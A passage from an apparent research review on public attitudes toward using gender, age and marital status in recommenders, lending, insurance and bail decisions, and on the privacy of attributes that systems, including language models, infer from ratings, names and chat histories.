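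People may accept the use of gender in recommendations because they assume it helps predict taste. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, tested whether it does, using two sets of film ratings and one of music listening. Their model learns a set of numbers for each user and each item, then gives the highest rank to the items whose numbers best match the user's. They trained one version on past behaviour alone and others with a single attribute added, such as gender, keeping everything else the same. They then compared each version's list of 50 items per user with what that person went on to choose.

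The ranking score in the table is higher when the items a person later chose are nearer the top of the list. The last column shows how many different films or artists the system recommended to at least one person.

| Data | Users | Ranking score without gender | Ranking score with gender | Change | Different items recommended, without and with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, smaller set | 845 | 0.0888 | 0.1042 | +17% | 970 and 825 |
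| Films, larger set | 5,755 | 0.0743 | 0.0731 | −2% | 1,988 and 1,703 |
| Music | 836 | 0.1985 | 0.2082 | +5% | 4,508 and 3,866 |

Using gender improved the ranking in the two small data sets and slightly worsened it in the large one. Using age improved the ranking by 13% in the smaller film set and worsened it by 3% in the larger. The music data did not include age, and none of the three sets included marital status. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so the smaller ones may be noise. In the larger film set, only the American state a person lived in improved the ranking.

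Adding gender had a more consistent effect on variety, with the system recommending 14% to 15% fewer different items in all three data sets. Someone who dislikes stereotyped suggestions might care more about this loss of variety than about a small gain in accuracy.

Every user in these tests had at least 20 recorded choices, so the experiment did not cover new users, about whom a site may know only gender and age.

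Slokom and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could work out a user's gender from the recommended list alone. They trained a classifier to guess it and scored the guesses from 0 to 1, giving both genders equal weight. When the recommender did not use gender, the classifier scored 0.49 on the smaller film set, 0.50 on the larger one and 0.49 on music. When it did, the scores were 0.53, 0.50 and 0.51.

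The researchers conclude that the lists carry a weak but consistent signal of gender, since the classifier always did better than guessing the more common gender every time. That baseline is easy to beat on this measure. Judging from the share of men and women in each dataset, tossing a coin would score about 0.47 on the film data and 0.50 on the music data. Compared with a coin toss, the film lists produced without gender revealed very little about it and the music lists revealed nothing, though a stronger classifier might have found more.

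Language models can also make recommendations. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) compares the lists a model produces for the same history of choices when the prompt describes the person as male and as female. The measure is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share six items score 6/14, or 0.43. Balancing the training data by gender did not improve any of the paper's gender-related measures, and it lowered the share of cases in which the right item was among the top ten from 12.47% to 11.32%. Balancing by age improved several, but not all, of the age-related measures.

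### Why might people tolerate gender here but not in lending?

None of these studies asked the same people about gender in both settings, so any explanation depends on comparing separate surveys. The most obvious explanation is that the stakes are lower in advertising. A refused loan can leave someone without a home, while a badly chosen shoe advertisement does almost no harm. Nobody has tested this by varying the stakes while keeping the attribute the same. Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because people would then object less to advertisers using their income than to lenders using it, and Americans seem to object more.

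Relevance explains more of the pattern. Income bears on whether someone can repay a loan, political views bear on which party's message will interest them, and many people presumably think gender bears on which clothes they will buy. Each attribute gets more support where the connection is easy to see. In the Dutch insurance survey, which measured perceived logic directly, those ratings closely tracked ratings of fairness, but no comparable study covers gender in advertising. Support seems to depend on whether people believe there is a connection. In the film and music tests, knowing someone's gender brought only a small and unreliable benefit.

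People may also accept recommendations partly because they can ignore them. However, 52% of Germans and 54% of Britons found personalised newspaper front pages unacceptable, although these are just as easy to ignore, while large majorities in both countries accepted personalised film suggestions. Perhaps readers worry about what the front page leaves out, because they cannot choose to look at it. Familiarity may also matter, since shops and magazines aimed advertisements at women or men long before the internet. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

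### Job, housing and credit advertising

An advertisement for a job, a flat or a loan can look like one for shoes, but people who never see it may miss an opportunity without knowing it. If people tolerate the use of gender in advertising because little is at stake, they are likely to tolerate it less in these advertisements. If their reason is instead that gender seems relevant to taste, their view of job advertisements will depend largely on whether they regard an interest in, for example, engineering jobs as a taste.

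Gender can affect who sees an advertisement at two stages. First, the advertiser may choose an audience, such as men aged 25 to 40. The platform then predicts who in that audience is likely to respond and shows the advertisement mostly to them. In March 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits brought by American civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postal code. The settlement left the platform's predictions in place.

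Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues examined those predictions in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying Facebook advertisements for real jobs and giving them all the same target audience. Despite the identical targeting, in the most extreme cases Facebook showed advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and advertisements for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female.

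The three-country survey took place a few months after the Facebook settlement, but its questions did not separate job or loan advertisements from any others. The 74% of Americans who accepted the use of gender may have been thinking of advertisements for clothes or cosmetics, so their answers are not evidence that they support showing engineering jobs mainly to men.

Recommendations can also affect who gets credit. Kiva is a website where members of the public lend small sums to people without access to ordinary banks. Sonboli and colleagues asked their student interviewees to imagine that it recommended borrowers to lenders. Many wanted to know why borrowers in some regions got less funding and how lending there could help. The lender using the recommender loses little if the list is skewed, but a borrower who drops down the list may not get the loan.

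## What reasons do people give for objecting?

In lending, insurance and advertising, people are more willing to let a company use a personal attribute when they can see why it matters. They also object that nobody chooses their sex or age, and many resent a company judging them by what others like them have done.

Few researchers have directly asked people why they object. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) counted six studies of how fair people find a model's inputs. In 2026, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues were still planning interviews about which inputs people regard as legitimate (*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*).

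### Eight properties of a feature

The most detailed attempt to explain these judgements is *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which reports a survey about bail, the decision whether a defendant may go free until trial. The survey questioned 576 Americans in September and October 2017. Of these, 380 roughly matched the census in gender, education and politics, and 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents read that judges in a Florida county used a computer program to help with bail decisions, and rated how fair it was for the program to consider each of ten features. The features came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

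The researchers expected people to judge a feature by eight properties drawn from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Respondents rated every feature on all eight, from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a respondent calling a feature fair changed with each extra point on a property, if the other seven ratings stayed the same.

| Property | What respondents judged | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
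|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the information matter for this decision? | 2.47 |
| Causing the outcome | Can it lead someone to breach bail? | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Can anyone assess it reliably? | 1.27 |
| Choice | Can the person change it by a decision? | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Can belonging to a legally protected group cause it? | 1.03 (may be chance) |
| Privacy | Is it private? | 0.95 |
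| Causing group disparity | Can using it harm legally protected groups? | 0.95 (may be chance) |
| Causing a vicious cycle | Can using it create a vicious cycle? | 0.84 |

Relevance mattered far more than any other reason. If a respondent has a 50% chance of calling a feature fair, rating its relevance one point higher raises that chance to 71%, while rating choice one point higher raises it only to 54%. In a separate pilot survey, where people picked their reasons from a list of the eight, they cited relevance in 74% of responses, and causing the outcome and reliability in more than 40% each.

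A simple statistical model predicted whether a person would call a feature fair from that person's eight ratings alone, and was right 87% to 88% of the time. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, guessing "fair" every time would have been right about 57% of the time. A single formula worked for most of them, which suggests that people weigh the rated properties in much the same way. They disagreed more about whether a feature has those properties, especially about causes and harm to protected groups. For example, two people may agree that only relevant information is fair to use but disagree about whether someone's neighbourhood is relevant.

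People who already dislike a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason, so the link between relevance and fairness doesn't prove that one produces the other. People in a second pilot survey, which never mentioned fairness, gave the features similar ratings on the eight properties, so the fairness question itself is less likely to have distorted the answers. But they could still have disliked a feature without being asked about fairness.

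None of the ten COMPAS features was gender, age or race, so applying the results to those attributes is an extrapolation. It is riskiest for the two properties that concern protected groups. These properties made no clear difference to how people judged the ten features, but they might matter a great deal for gender. Gender itself defines protected groups, so it would probably score higher on both properties than school grades or housing. People clearly object to much more than the use of protected attributes. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 71% thought it unfair to consider a defendant's education and behaviour at school, and 70% said the same about the quality of their social life.

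In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), left-leaning respondents rated the use of eight features in bail decisions as less fair, on average, than right-leaning respondents did.

### Why do people treat age differently from sex?

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer American experiment on age, sex and race in a similar setting. The analysis covers 234 participants, all with a bachelor's degree. They judged pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had labelled one defendant high-risk and the other low-risk. At the end, 91.5% of participants said such a model should use criminal history, 35.5% said age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race.

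The written comments help explain the gap between age and sex. Of 66 comments that mentioned age, about 52 used it as a reason for calling the different labels fair or unfair. Only about 7 of the 21 comments on sex did so, and most of the others dismissed it. Several people thought a younger defendant "may not be as mature" and had more years ahead in which to offend. Others said an older defendant had had time to change, since a conviction might date from decades earlier. The comments were optional, so they may overrepresent people with strong views. Showing participants the defendants' ages made no statistically significant difference to how often they called the labels fair.

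Loan officers have similar reasons for treating age as a special case. In the *Towards Responsible AI* workshops, held in autumn 2020 with six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank, age proved harder to settle than gender. The loan officers mentioned that young applicants have short credit histories, and that a bank may see an older applicant as too great a risk if repayment would take many years. Nobody in the workshops offered a comparable reason for using gender.

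The loan officers did not necessarily approve of the result. One listed the disadvantage to younger people as a problem in lending, along with the penalty on foreigners. The officers mostly judged fairness by whether an applicant could afford the loan, and one asked, "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?" The data scientists paid more attention to differences between groups. One pointed out that gender could affect the decision through the bank's risk grade, and that the bank would have to decide whether to accept that.

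Some members of the public also judge fairness by affordability. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), 388 people, most of them in Europe, examined a loan model's decisions online. When asked how they had judged its fairness, 26% mentioned affordability, 16% equal opportunity and 15% similar treatment of similar applicants.

### Gender, age and a telephone number

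In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues asked 30 people without AI expertise to think aloud while checking a credit model for unfairness, in individual sessions of nearly two hours. The analysis covers 26 of them. Participants chose from 20 features in a German data set of 1,000 people, and many chose features that no discrimination law mentions.

| Feature | Participants who selected it for protection (of 26) |
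|---|---|
| Gender | 21 |
| Foreign worker | 21 |
| Age | 20 |
| Registered telephone | 15 |
| Number of dependants | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

Sixteen participants said they chose gender, age or foreign-worker status because it had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Twelve objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels, and one of them compared it to "looking at others through tinted glasses". Luo and colleagues did not count these reasons separately for each attribute. Participants also objected to the telephone field, which recorded whether the applicant had a registered number, although a telephone is not an inherent trait. One called the field "just nonsense". Eight people said they protected some of the other features because AI should not prejudge people's choices, such as what they wanted the money for.

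Selecting a feature for protection meant asking that the model's results not be biased against people because of it, but not necessarily that the lender leave it out. Only three of the 26 also asked for features to be left out, such as gender and the telephone. Some of the others came close to asking for this. Five participants wanted to check age by changing only an applicant's age and seeing whether the decision changed, a test that a model that doesn't use age would always pass.

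The researchers set aside the other four participants' answers because these participants were more concerned with what the model should use than with its results. They wanted it to use information about a person's ability to pay, but not gender.

People probably think of gender and age less readily than the counts suggest, because the software marked both as legally protected. The counts provide no information about marital status because the original data combined personal status and gender in a single field, and the researchers kept only gender.

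### A refused loan

People may react differently when an attribute counts against them than when they see it on a list. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) reports a test of this in June 2020 with 800 members of a consumer panel. Each participant imagined that a bank's AI had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. The details came from a real woman in the German credit data whom the model rejected but would have accepted as a man. Half saw "Gender: Female" among the facts the AI had used, and the others saw the same refusal with gender left out.

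Participants also got one of three explanations or none. The first was a bar chart of how much each fact had helped or harmed the application. The second was a table of points, in which men got 39 and women 37. The third was advice on how changing the amount or length of the loan would have led to approval.

When the bar chart included gender, participants rated the decision as less fair (3.3 against 3.7 on a five-point scale) and trusted it less. With the points table, the fairness ratings differed too little to rule out chance, but 51% wrote a critical comment when gender was included, compared with 35% when it was not. With the advice, people reacted in almost the same way whether or not the AI had used gender (38% and 39% wrote something critical). Everyone in the gender condition had read that the AI used gender. Evidently many did not object until something drew their attention to its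 effect, although people surveyed about a list of things a lender could use rate gender among the least acceptable.

The points table was a poor test because, according to the paper's appendix, the total was the same in both versions and included no points for gender. A careful reader could have concluded that gender had not counted. Women's fairness ratings fell more than men's when the AI used gender, but John-Mathews tested the two groups separately, and the difference between them may be due to chance. The men also had to imagine that they were women.

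In about three quarters of the critical comments, people disputed the decision itself and wanted the bank to give more weight to facts about them, such as five years of steady work. In the rest, they rejected the procedure altogether as arbitrary or inhuman.

### What if the attribute does predict?

The most common objection is that gender has nothing to do with repaying a loan. This is partly a factual claim, and it may be false. In the American accounts from 1964, single men defaulted more than twice as often as single women. Someone who objects only because they think gender doesn't predict default would have to drop the objection if a lender produced figures like these.

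Most objectors seem to think that a fact can help with a prediction and still not be relevant. Kiviat told respondents that every type of data on the list helped with the prediction, and they still considered gender somewhat unfair to use. They may think that a fact is relevant only if it helps to explain why this person would or wouldn't repay. Income meets that standard because people repay loans out of it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical electricity company that demands a deposit of 1,000 euros from people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. The pattern might be perfectly accurate, but a customer who fits it would not learn from it why the company considers her a risk.

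A lender can reply that it cannot observe everything that explains repayment. If men default more often than women with the same income, debts and payment record, gender carries information about some factor the lender hasn't measured. If the lender ignores gender, women pay for some of the men's defaults. The objector's best answer is that the lender should identify that factor and measure it directly. This works only if the lender can do so at a reasonable cost and without prying, which is often doubtful.

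The objection that gender is irrelevant has some force even when the statistics are sound, because nobody in these studies convincingly explained why being a man would make someone miss a payment. The objection is weaker for age, which is obviously connected to driving experience and to the years left to repay a loan. But an insurer can ask how long someone has held a licence, and a lender can check whether the loan would end before the applicant expects to retire. The more of these facts a company collects, the less reason it has to use age as well.

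Marital status falls in between. Marriage can bring a second income, which matters to a lender. But if that is why the lender considers marital status, it should ask about household income instead. It would then have the right information about an unmarried couple who share their wages, and about a married applicant whose spouse earns nothing.

### Does it matter that nobody chose it?

Many people think it is unfair to disadvantage someone for a circumstance they did not choose. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trace this idea to luck egalitarianism, the philosophical view that people should bear the consequences of their voluntary choices but not of bad luck. Under this view, a surcharge for being a man is more clearly unfair than one for speeding.

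A general rule against using features that people did not choose would exclude too much in lending. Income depends partly on the family and town a person was born into, and an illness can ruin a payment record. A lender that ignored everything unchosen would have little information left and would lend to people who could not repay, which would be bad for them too. People don't seem to follow the rule, since Kiviat's respondents accepted the use of income but rejected the use of grocery purchases. It is more plausible that lack of choice makes an unfair practice worse, as when a lender judges people by a feature that is a poor guide to them and that they cannot change.

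Gender is the clearest case for objection because few people ever change it, and no one should have to do so to get a cheaper loan. If an insurer charges men an extra 100 euros a year, a man who drives for fifty years pays 5,000 euros more than a woman with the same driving record.

Nobody can choose their age either, but everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages. A driver who pays more at 20 pays less at 40, so if the rules stay the same, two people who drive over the same span of ages pay the same in total. This is a good reason to worry less about age than about gender in insurance. It is less persuasive in lending, where timing matters. Approval at 45 does not make up for a refusal that stopped someone from starting a business at 22, and a person refused at 75 cannot wait for a more favourable age.

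The element of choice in marital status ought to make its use only somewhat more acceptable, because people do not choose to be widowed, one spouse can end a marriage against the other's wishes, and someone who wants to marry needs a willing partner. Even when the choice is free, a lender may have no business rewarding it. Many people would resent a lender charging single people more, precisely because marriage is such a personal decision. Eight of Luo and colleagues' participants said that AI should not prejudge people's choices. They were discussing other features, such as the purpose of a loan, but their reasoning applies here too. So a person can consistently object to using gender because nobody chooses it and to using marital status because people should be free to choose it.

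### Does every prediction judge people by a group average?

In workshops that Nakao and colleagues held with lay people in the United States, Britain and Japan, one participant said that "unfair is being stereotyped" and gave the example of a lender guessing someone's community from a postcode. The participant objected to a company treating a person as a typical member of a group, but every statistical prediction involves doing this.

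The invented lender from the start of this report refuses a loan to an unmarried woman who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment, because her predicted chance of default is 11.9%. If the model is accurate, about 881 of every 1,000 women like her would have repaid. She would have got the loan if she had been married, with a predicted risk of 9.1%, or if she had missed no payments, with a predicted risk of 7.6%. In both comparisons, the lender relies on how other people behaved and turns away the same 881 women who would have repaid. Anyone who objects to all judgement by group averages must therefore also object to the use of missed payments, which hardly anybody does.

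A better version of the complaint is about what puts a person in the group. The woman missed the payment herself, and she can improve her record by paying on time. Her marital status groups her with strangers whose defaults she had no part in, and careful budgeting can't change that. Kiviat's finding that people dislike morally mixed groups fits this version. The argument is imperfect, because people also miss payments through bank errors and illness. But it explains how people can accept the use of credit scores and reject the use of gender without contradicting themselves.

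Finland's ombudsman demanded only that a group average not outweigh facts about the individual. Under that rule, a lender could still use gender as a minor factor alongside a full financial record, which many objectors would reject.

All these versions count heavily against using gender, since it divides people into two enormous groups that each contain every kind of borrower. They also count against using marital status, since "unmarried" covers widows, students and people who live with a partner. A lender could separate these groups, but it would have to ask more personal questions, which raises a separate objection about privacy.

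Age is the hardest case for people who want applicants judged individually. An applicant of 19 may have no loans, no missed payments and only a few months of wages, so the lender has little to judge her on. If it ignores her age, it still has to rely on an average, perhaps for everyone with a short credit history, and most of those people may also be young. The practical alternative is to help her build a record, for example by offering a small first loan or counting the rent she has paid on time. Kiviat's respondents rated rent payments as the fairest information for a lender to use.

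### Does past exclusion make a difference?

History is prominent in political arguments about credit, but it was not among the main reasons people gave Luo and colleagues. Unlike the other three arguments, the argument from history explains why people should worry more about marital status than about an equally unhelpful feature, such as the colour of a car.

Data can carry past exclusion into new decisions. When American creditors put a couple's accounts in the husband's name, a woman who later separated had little credit history of her own. The next lender could refuse her for that reason without asking whether she had ever been married, and she would still have little credit history. This kind of vicious cycle made respondents in the bail survey less willing to call a feature fair. Exclusion also accumulates, so a surcharge that would be a nuisance to most people does more harm to those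 whom lenders have already kept from buying a home or starting a business.

One reply is that past exclusion justifies protecting only the people who suffered it. American lenders in the 1970s demanded male co-signers from single women. A lender that now offers women lower rates because they default less often is not repeating that, and may even be making up for it. Past exclusion is also a weak basis for the complaint of the man in rural Finland who lost points for being male. Supporters of a rule that protects both sexes can answer that statistics change. A lender allowed to favour women this year could favour men as soon as the figures reversed, and applicants would have no way of knowing which group was favoured.

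The argument is strong for gender in lending but much weaker for gender in car insurance, where young men have often paid higher prices. It is also weaker for age. Companies have turned people away for being old or young, but children do not inherit their parents' age, so age discrimination does not pass a disadvantage from parents to children in the same way.

The history of discrimination by marital status is mostly about women. Creditors made wives reapply for credit and discounted their wages, while husbands kept their accounts. This history is a strong reason to object to any model that treats married women differently from married men. It is a weaker reason to object to a model that penalizes all unmarried applicants equally, unless most of them are women, as they might be at a lender with many widowed customers.

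## How do inference and profiling add to the objection?

Most of the objections so far concern attributes the company already has on file. A company with no record of someone's gender, age or marital status can often estimate it from other data. People may then also object that the company used things they did for an unrelated reason, guessed wrong, or expected them to behave like a typical woman or a typical pensioner. They may have no way to find out whether it did any of this.

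### How a system estimates an attribute

The simplest way to estimate a person's gender and age is from their first name. Birth records show how many girls and boys received each name in each year. If 9,900 of the 10,000 people with a certain name are women, and most were born between 1955 and 1970, then a customer with that name in 2026 is probably a woman in her late fifties or sixties.

Language models pick up such associations from text, without a table of births. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models complete sentences by choosing between two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models favoured names that were older and less stereotypically male, and gender affected their choices more than age or race did. So a model can respond to the gender a name suggests without being asked to guess anyone's gender. Models differ in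 how closely their associations match people's. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), several models rated 80 names for gender, age, class and ethnic background. Their ratings generally matched people's best on gender, but one model's ratings of ethnicity ran opposite to people's.

Purchases can reveal more about marital status than a first name does. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 customers got married in the past year. Thirty of them bought thank-you cards, and so did 38 of the other 950. The shop learns this pattern from customers whose status it knows, then labels every buyer of the cards as newly married. The label is wrong for 38 of the 68 buyers, even though newly married customers are 15 times as likely as the others to buy the cards. A change of surname on the account would improve the guess, but when few people have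 an attribute, even a strong clue leads to many people being wrongly labeled.

Relationship status seems harder to detect than gender. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published a study of people's Facebook "likes". Given one man and one woman, their model correctly identified which was which 93% of the time. Given one single person and one in a relationship, it was right only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

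An AI assistant has much more information to draw on, because people describe their lives to it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, separate two steps. A system first extracts facts the user has stated, such as that she wants help with an email asking for sick leave. It then combines those facts with general knowledge to reach conclusions she never stated, perhaps about her health or how she gets on with her manager. A model could infer marital status in the same way. If someone asks how couples divide a pension, and later asks about two-bedroom flats near his children's school, a model could reasonably guess that he is getting divorced, even though he hasn't mentioned it.

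People may never notice that a company has inferred their gender, age or marital status. A form at least shows applicants what the company wants to know, whereas a shop that infers these traits doesn't have to ask. There may not even be a readable label to find, because many recommenders store each user as a row of numbers, and some combination of those numbers may correlate with gender without anyone having named it.

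### Guessing gender from film ratings

In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider, such as an advertiser, a bank or an insurer, could infer users' gender from their film ratings.

The researchers recruited 630 people through social media and email, most of them students or teachers, and first asked them how much they liked each of 21 film genres. Men had a stronger preference for action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war films, and women for animation, drama, family and romance.

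The researchers then turned to two public sets of film ratings, from MovieLens and Yahoo. For each user, they counted how many times genres from the men's list appeared among the films the user had rated, and did the same for the women's list. Someone who had rated an action-crime film and a romantic drama would score two on each count. The researchers trained a classifier on the ratings and these two counts, using users labeled with their gender, and then had it predict the gender of the others.

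The best classifier correctly identified the gender of 82% of MovieLens users and 78% of Yahoo users. Without the genre counts, its accuracy was still 80% and 76%, so most of the information was already in the ratings. Most users of both sites were men, so guessing "man" every time would have been right for 72% and 71% of users.

The errors are easier to see as numbers of people. The table shows roughly how the best classifier would sort the 6,040 MovieLens users, working back from the accuracy measures in the paper. (The paper describes men as the group these measures refer to, but the figures are only arithmetically possible if they refer to women.)

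| Actual gender | Labelled as a woman | Labelled as a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1,709 women | about 1,330 | about 380 |
| 4,331 men | about 750 | about 3,580 |

More than a third of the people labelled as women were men. This might not matter to an advertiser, since the list still contains far more women than a random one would. It might matter more to the 1,130 people who were mislabelled, especially if an insurer buys the labels.

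Roy and colleagues also report that 74.5% of MovieLens users and 72.5% of Yahoo users had ratings that fit gender stereotypes, which they treat as a serious privacy problem. The privacy problem is real, but these percentages are poor evidence of stereotypical taste. The men's list is longer and includes popular genres such as action and comedy. If every user, including the women, had rated more films from the men's list than from the women's, the same calculation would have given 72% and 71%, because those are the shares of users who are men.

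The risk of inference lies in the ratings that go into a recommender, which reveal a good deal about a user's gender. In tests by Slokom and colleagues, the lists that a recommender produced revealed almost nothing about it.

### Unexpected, wrong, stereotyped or hidden

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what a model can infer from it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each rated about twelve inferences about themselves, 215 in all. Each participant picked half of their inferences, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive.

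The 18 participants rated their comfort at an average of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and "interested" was the feeling they reported most strongly. However, 14 of them gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference. The combination of intrusion and surprise upset them most.

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
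| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman learned that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone could work it out from her earlier conversations. Twelve participants objected that an inference fell outside what they used ChatGPT for. One used it mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. This objection to unexpected use applies to true inferences as well as false ones. Participants called 166 inferences accurate but considered 23 of them not worth the system having.

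Misclassification is a separate problem. In 22 cases, participants found an inference both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant. Another had asked for something once, and the system described it as a habit.

Age estimation has made this complaint common. In August 2025 YouTube began estimating the ages of American users from signals such as what they search for and watch, and how long they have had an account. If the system judges someone to be under 18, YouTube turns off personalised advertising and restricts some content, whatever birth date the person gave. OpenAI began rolling out a similar system for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals that include the times of day when a person is active. Adults whom either system mistakes for teenagers can correct the error, for example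 with a selfie, or on YouTube with a credit card or identity document. A petition against YouTube's system drew tens of thousands of signatures, and critics particularly objected to handing over such documents. If a service with 100 million adult users misjudged even 2% of them, two million would have to prove their age or accept a restricted account.

Systems that guess users' ages to protect children complicate the case against inference. Someone can support a video site guessing which users are 13 and still object to a lender guessing which applicants are 63. More accurate guesses mean that fewer adults have to show a document, but they also require the site to examine more closely what everyone watches.

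A correct guess can still lead to stereotyping. If a site wrongly labels a woman who mostly watches war films as a man, its suggestions may still suit her very well. If she corrects the label, the site may start recommending romances. Accurate data would then have made the service worse for her, so a right to correct mistakes doesn't answer the complaint about stereotyping.

Users of AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, have raised similar objections to inferences about their personality. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) said the AI always treated them as "introverted", although they were sometimes outgoing. Another often confided in the AI, which inferred that they wanted a listener and not advice. "I do not need him to be a listener," the participant objected. Neither example concerns gender or age, but both participants disliked having one trait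 stand for all of their behaviour, as people do with gender stereotypes.

The last complaint is that people cannot see or correct the profile. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study could object to particular inferences only because the researchers had built a tool that displayed them. One wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong." In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some users of AI companions reported deleting conversations to influence what the AI "knew" about them, though one was sure that the provider kept a copy.

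This evidence comes from small groups of willing users. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were very familiar with AI. They saw the inferences about them privately, and nobody could use them to set a price or refuse a loan. The average comfort of 4.0 therefore doesn't show how people would feel about a lender making such inferences. The paper also doesn't give separate results for gender, age or marital status.

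### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why people can be upset when a true and unembarrassing fact about them reaches the wrong recipient. On this view, privacy means that information moves in the way people have reason to expect from the setting in which they shared it, not that it stays secret. Their expectations depend on five things: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient, and the conditions on which it is sent.

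Suppose a woman tells her pension provider that she is married, so that it can pay her husband if she dies first. The provider passes this to a sister company that sells loans and uses marital status to set interest rates. She would have good reason to object, even if she got a cheaper loan, because the recipient and the conditions of sharing have changed. This is true even though her marriage isn't secret, since she wears a ring.

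In *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in May 2019 with 329 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk and a representative sample of 511 Dutch people. Each person rated up to 32 short scenarios. A typical scenario might describe an advertising agency using a year of someone's browsing history to infer their political views, in order to personalise advertising. The researchers randomly varied who used the data, the type and amount of data, what the user inferred from it and for what purpose.

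In both the United States and the Netherlands, people's concern depended on what was inferred about them and for what purpose. Inferring sexual orientation worried them most, and inferring their health or the places they visit worried them less, by up to about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The purpose made a bigger difference to Americans, who were about half a point more concerned when the aim was a national database of citizens than when it was better traffic flow. Personalised advertising was among the more worrying purposes in both countries. The kind of data used, such as emails or location, clearly affected how concerned Americans were, but not the Dutch.

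This partly supports Nissenbaum's theory. Context changed people's answers, but only slightly, and concern was high overall, averaging 4.20 out of 5 in the United States and 3.95 in the Netherlands. Many scenarios would alarm almost anyone, such as an employer's personnel department reading staff emails to infer their sexual orientation. None of the scenarios involved inferring gender, age or marital status. Inferring these would probably have caused less concern than inferring sexual orientation did, since most people in the 2019 survey by Kozyreva and colleagues accepted the use of gender and age in advertising, but this is a guess.

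Who used the inference made a larger difference in Monteiro and colleagues' study, where people judged real inferences about themselves. Their comfort averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve its conversations with them, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if other companies' software acted on it. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but had no agreement with the others.

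The theory has trouble with unfair customs. An American woman in 1970 expected a lender to ask whether she was married, so the question was appropriate if judged by expectation alone. Nissenbaum answers that people can criticise a customary flow of information if it works against the purposes of the setting or against wider values, such as equality. That seems right, but it means that people cannot rely on expectation and must still argue about whether marital status has any proper place in a lending decision.

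Expectations can also shift because people have given up. If everyone comes to assume that shops guess their age and marital status, it will no longer surprise them, and a survey might find less concern even if nobody has come to approve of the practice.

### Resignation and lack of control

Many Americans seem to have given up on controlling what marketers learn about them online. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports an Annenberg survey of 2,014 American adults from August and September 2022. It found that 91% wanted this control, but 79% had come to believe they had little of it. The researchers describe the 74% who agreed with both statements as resigned, up from 58% in the 2015 Annenberg survey that introduced the measure. Part of the increase may be because the 2015 survey was conducted by telephone, while most people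 in 2022 answered online.

Most respondents rejected profiling even when the question mentioned a benefit, with 61% disagreeing that it was okay for a shop to use its information to "create a picture" of them that improved its service. Only 18% said they didn't care what companies learned about them online. But when Turow and colleagues described a supermarket offering discounts in return for personal information, 47% said they would accept.

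Turow and colleagues argue that such behaviour mostly reflects resignation, though companies sometimes take it as proof that people are content with the exchange. Their evidence is that 81% of those who accepted the supermarket's offer were resigned. But 74% of all respondents were resigned, which implies that about 68% of those who did not accept were too. Resignation is therefore somewhat more common among people who take the discount, but some may just want cheaper groceries. The survey doesn't show that resignation is why they accept, although it does make it hard to treat their acceptance as approval.

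People also know little about the rules. Only 44% realised that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission, and 77% answered nine or fewer of 17 true-or-false questions correctly. People who don't know that a company can sell their data are unlikely to ask what it has inferred from that data.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, gave 15 people a tool for exploring how profiling works by testing why they see particular advertisements. The tool uses a language model to invent several people who differ mainly in one attribute, such as a young, a middle-aged and an old version of the same person, and to give each a matching browsing history. It then loads each history into a browser, visits websites and collects the advertisements that appear.

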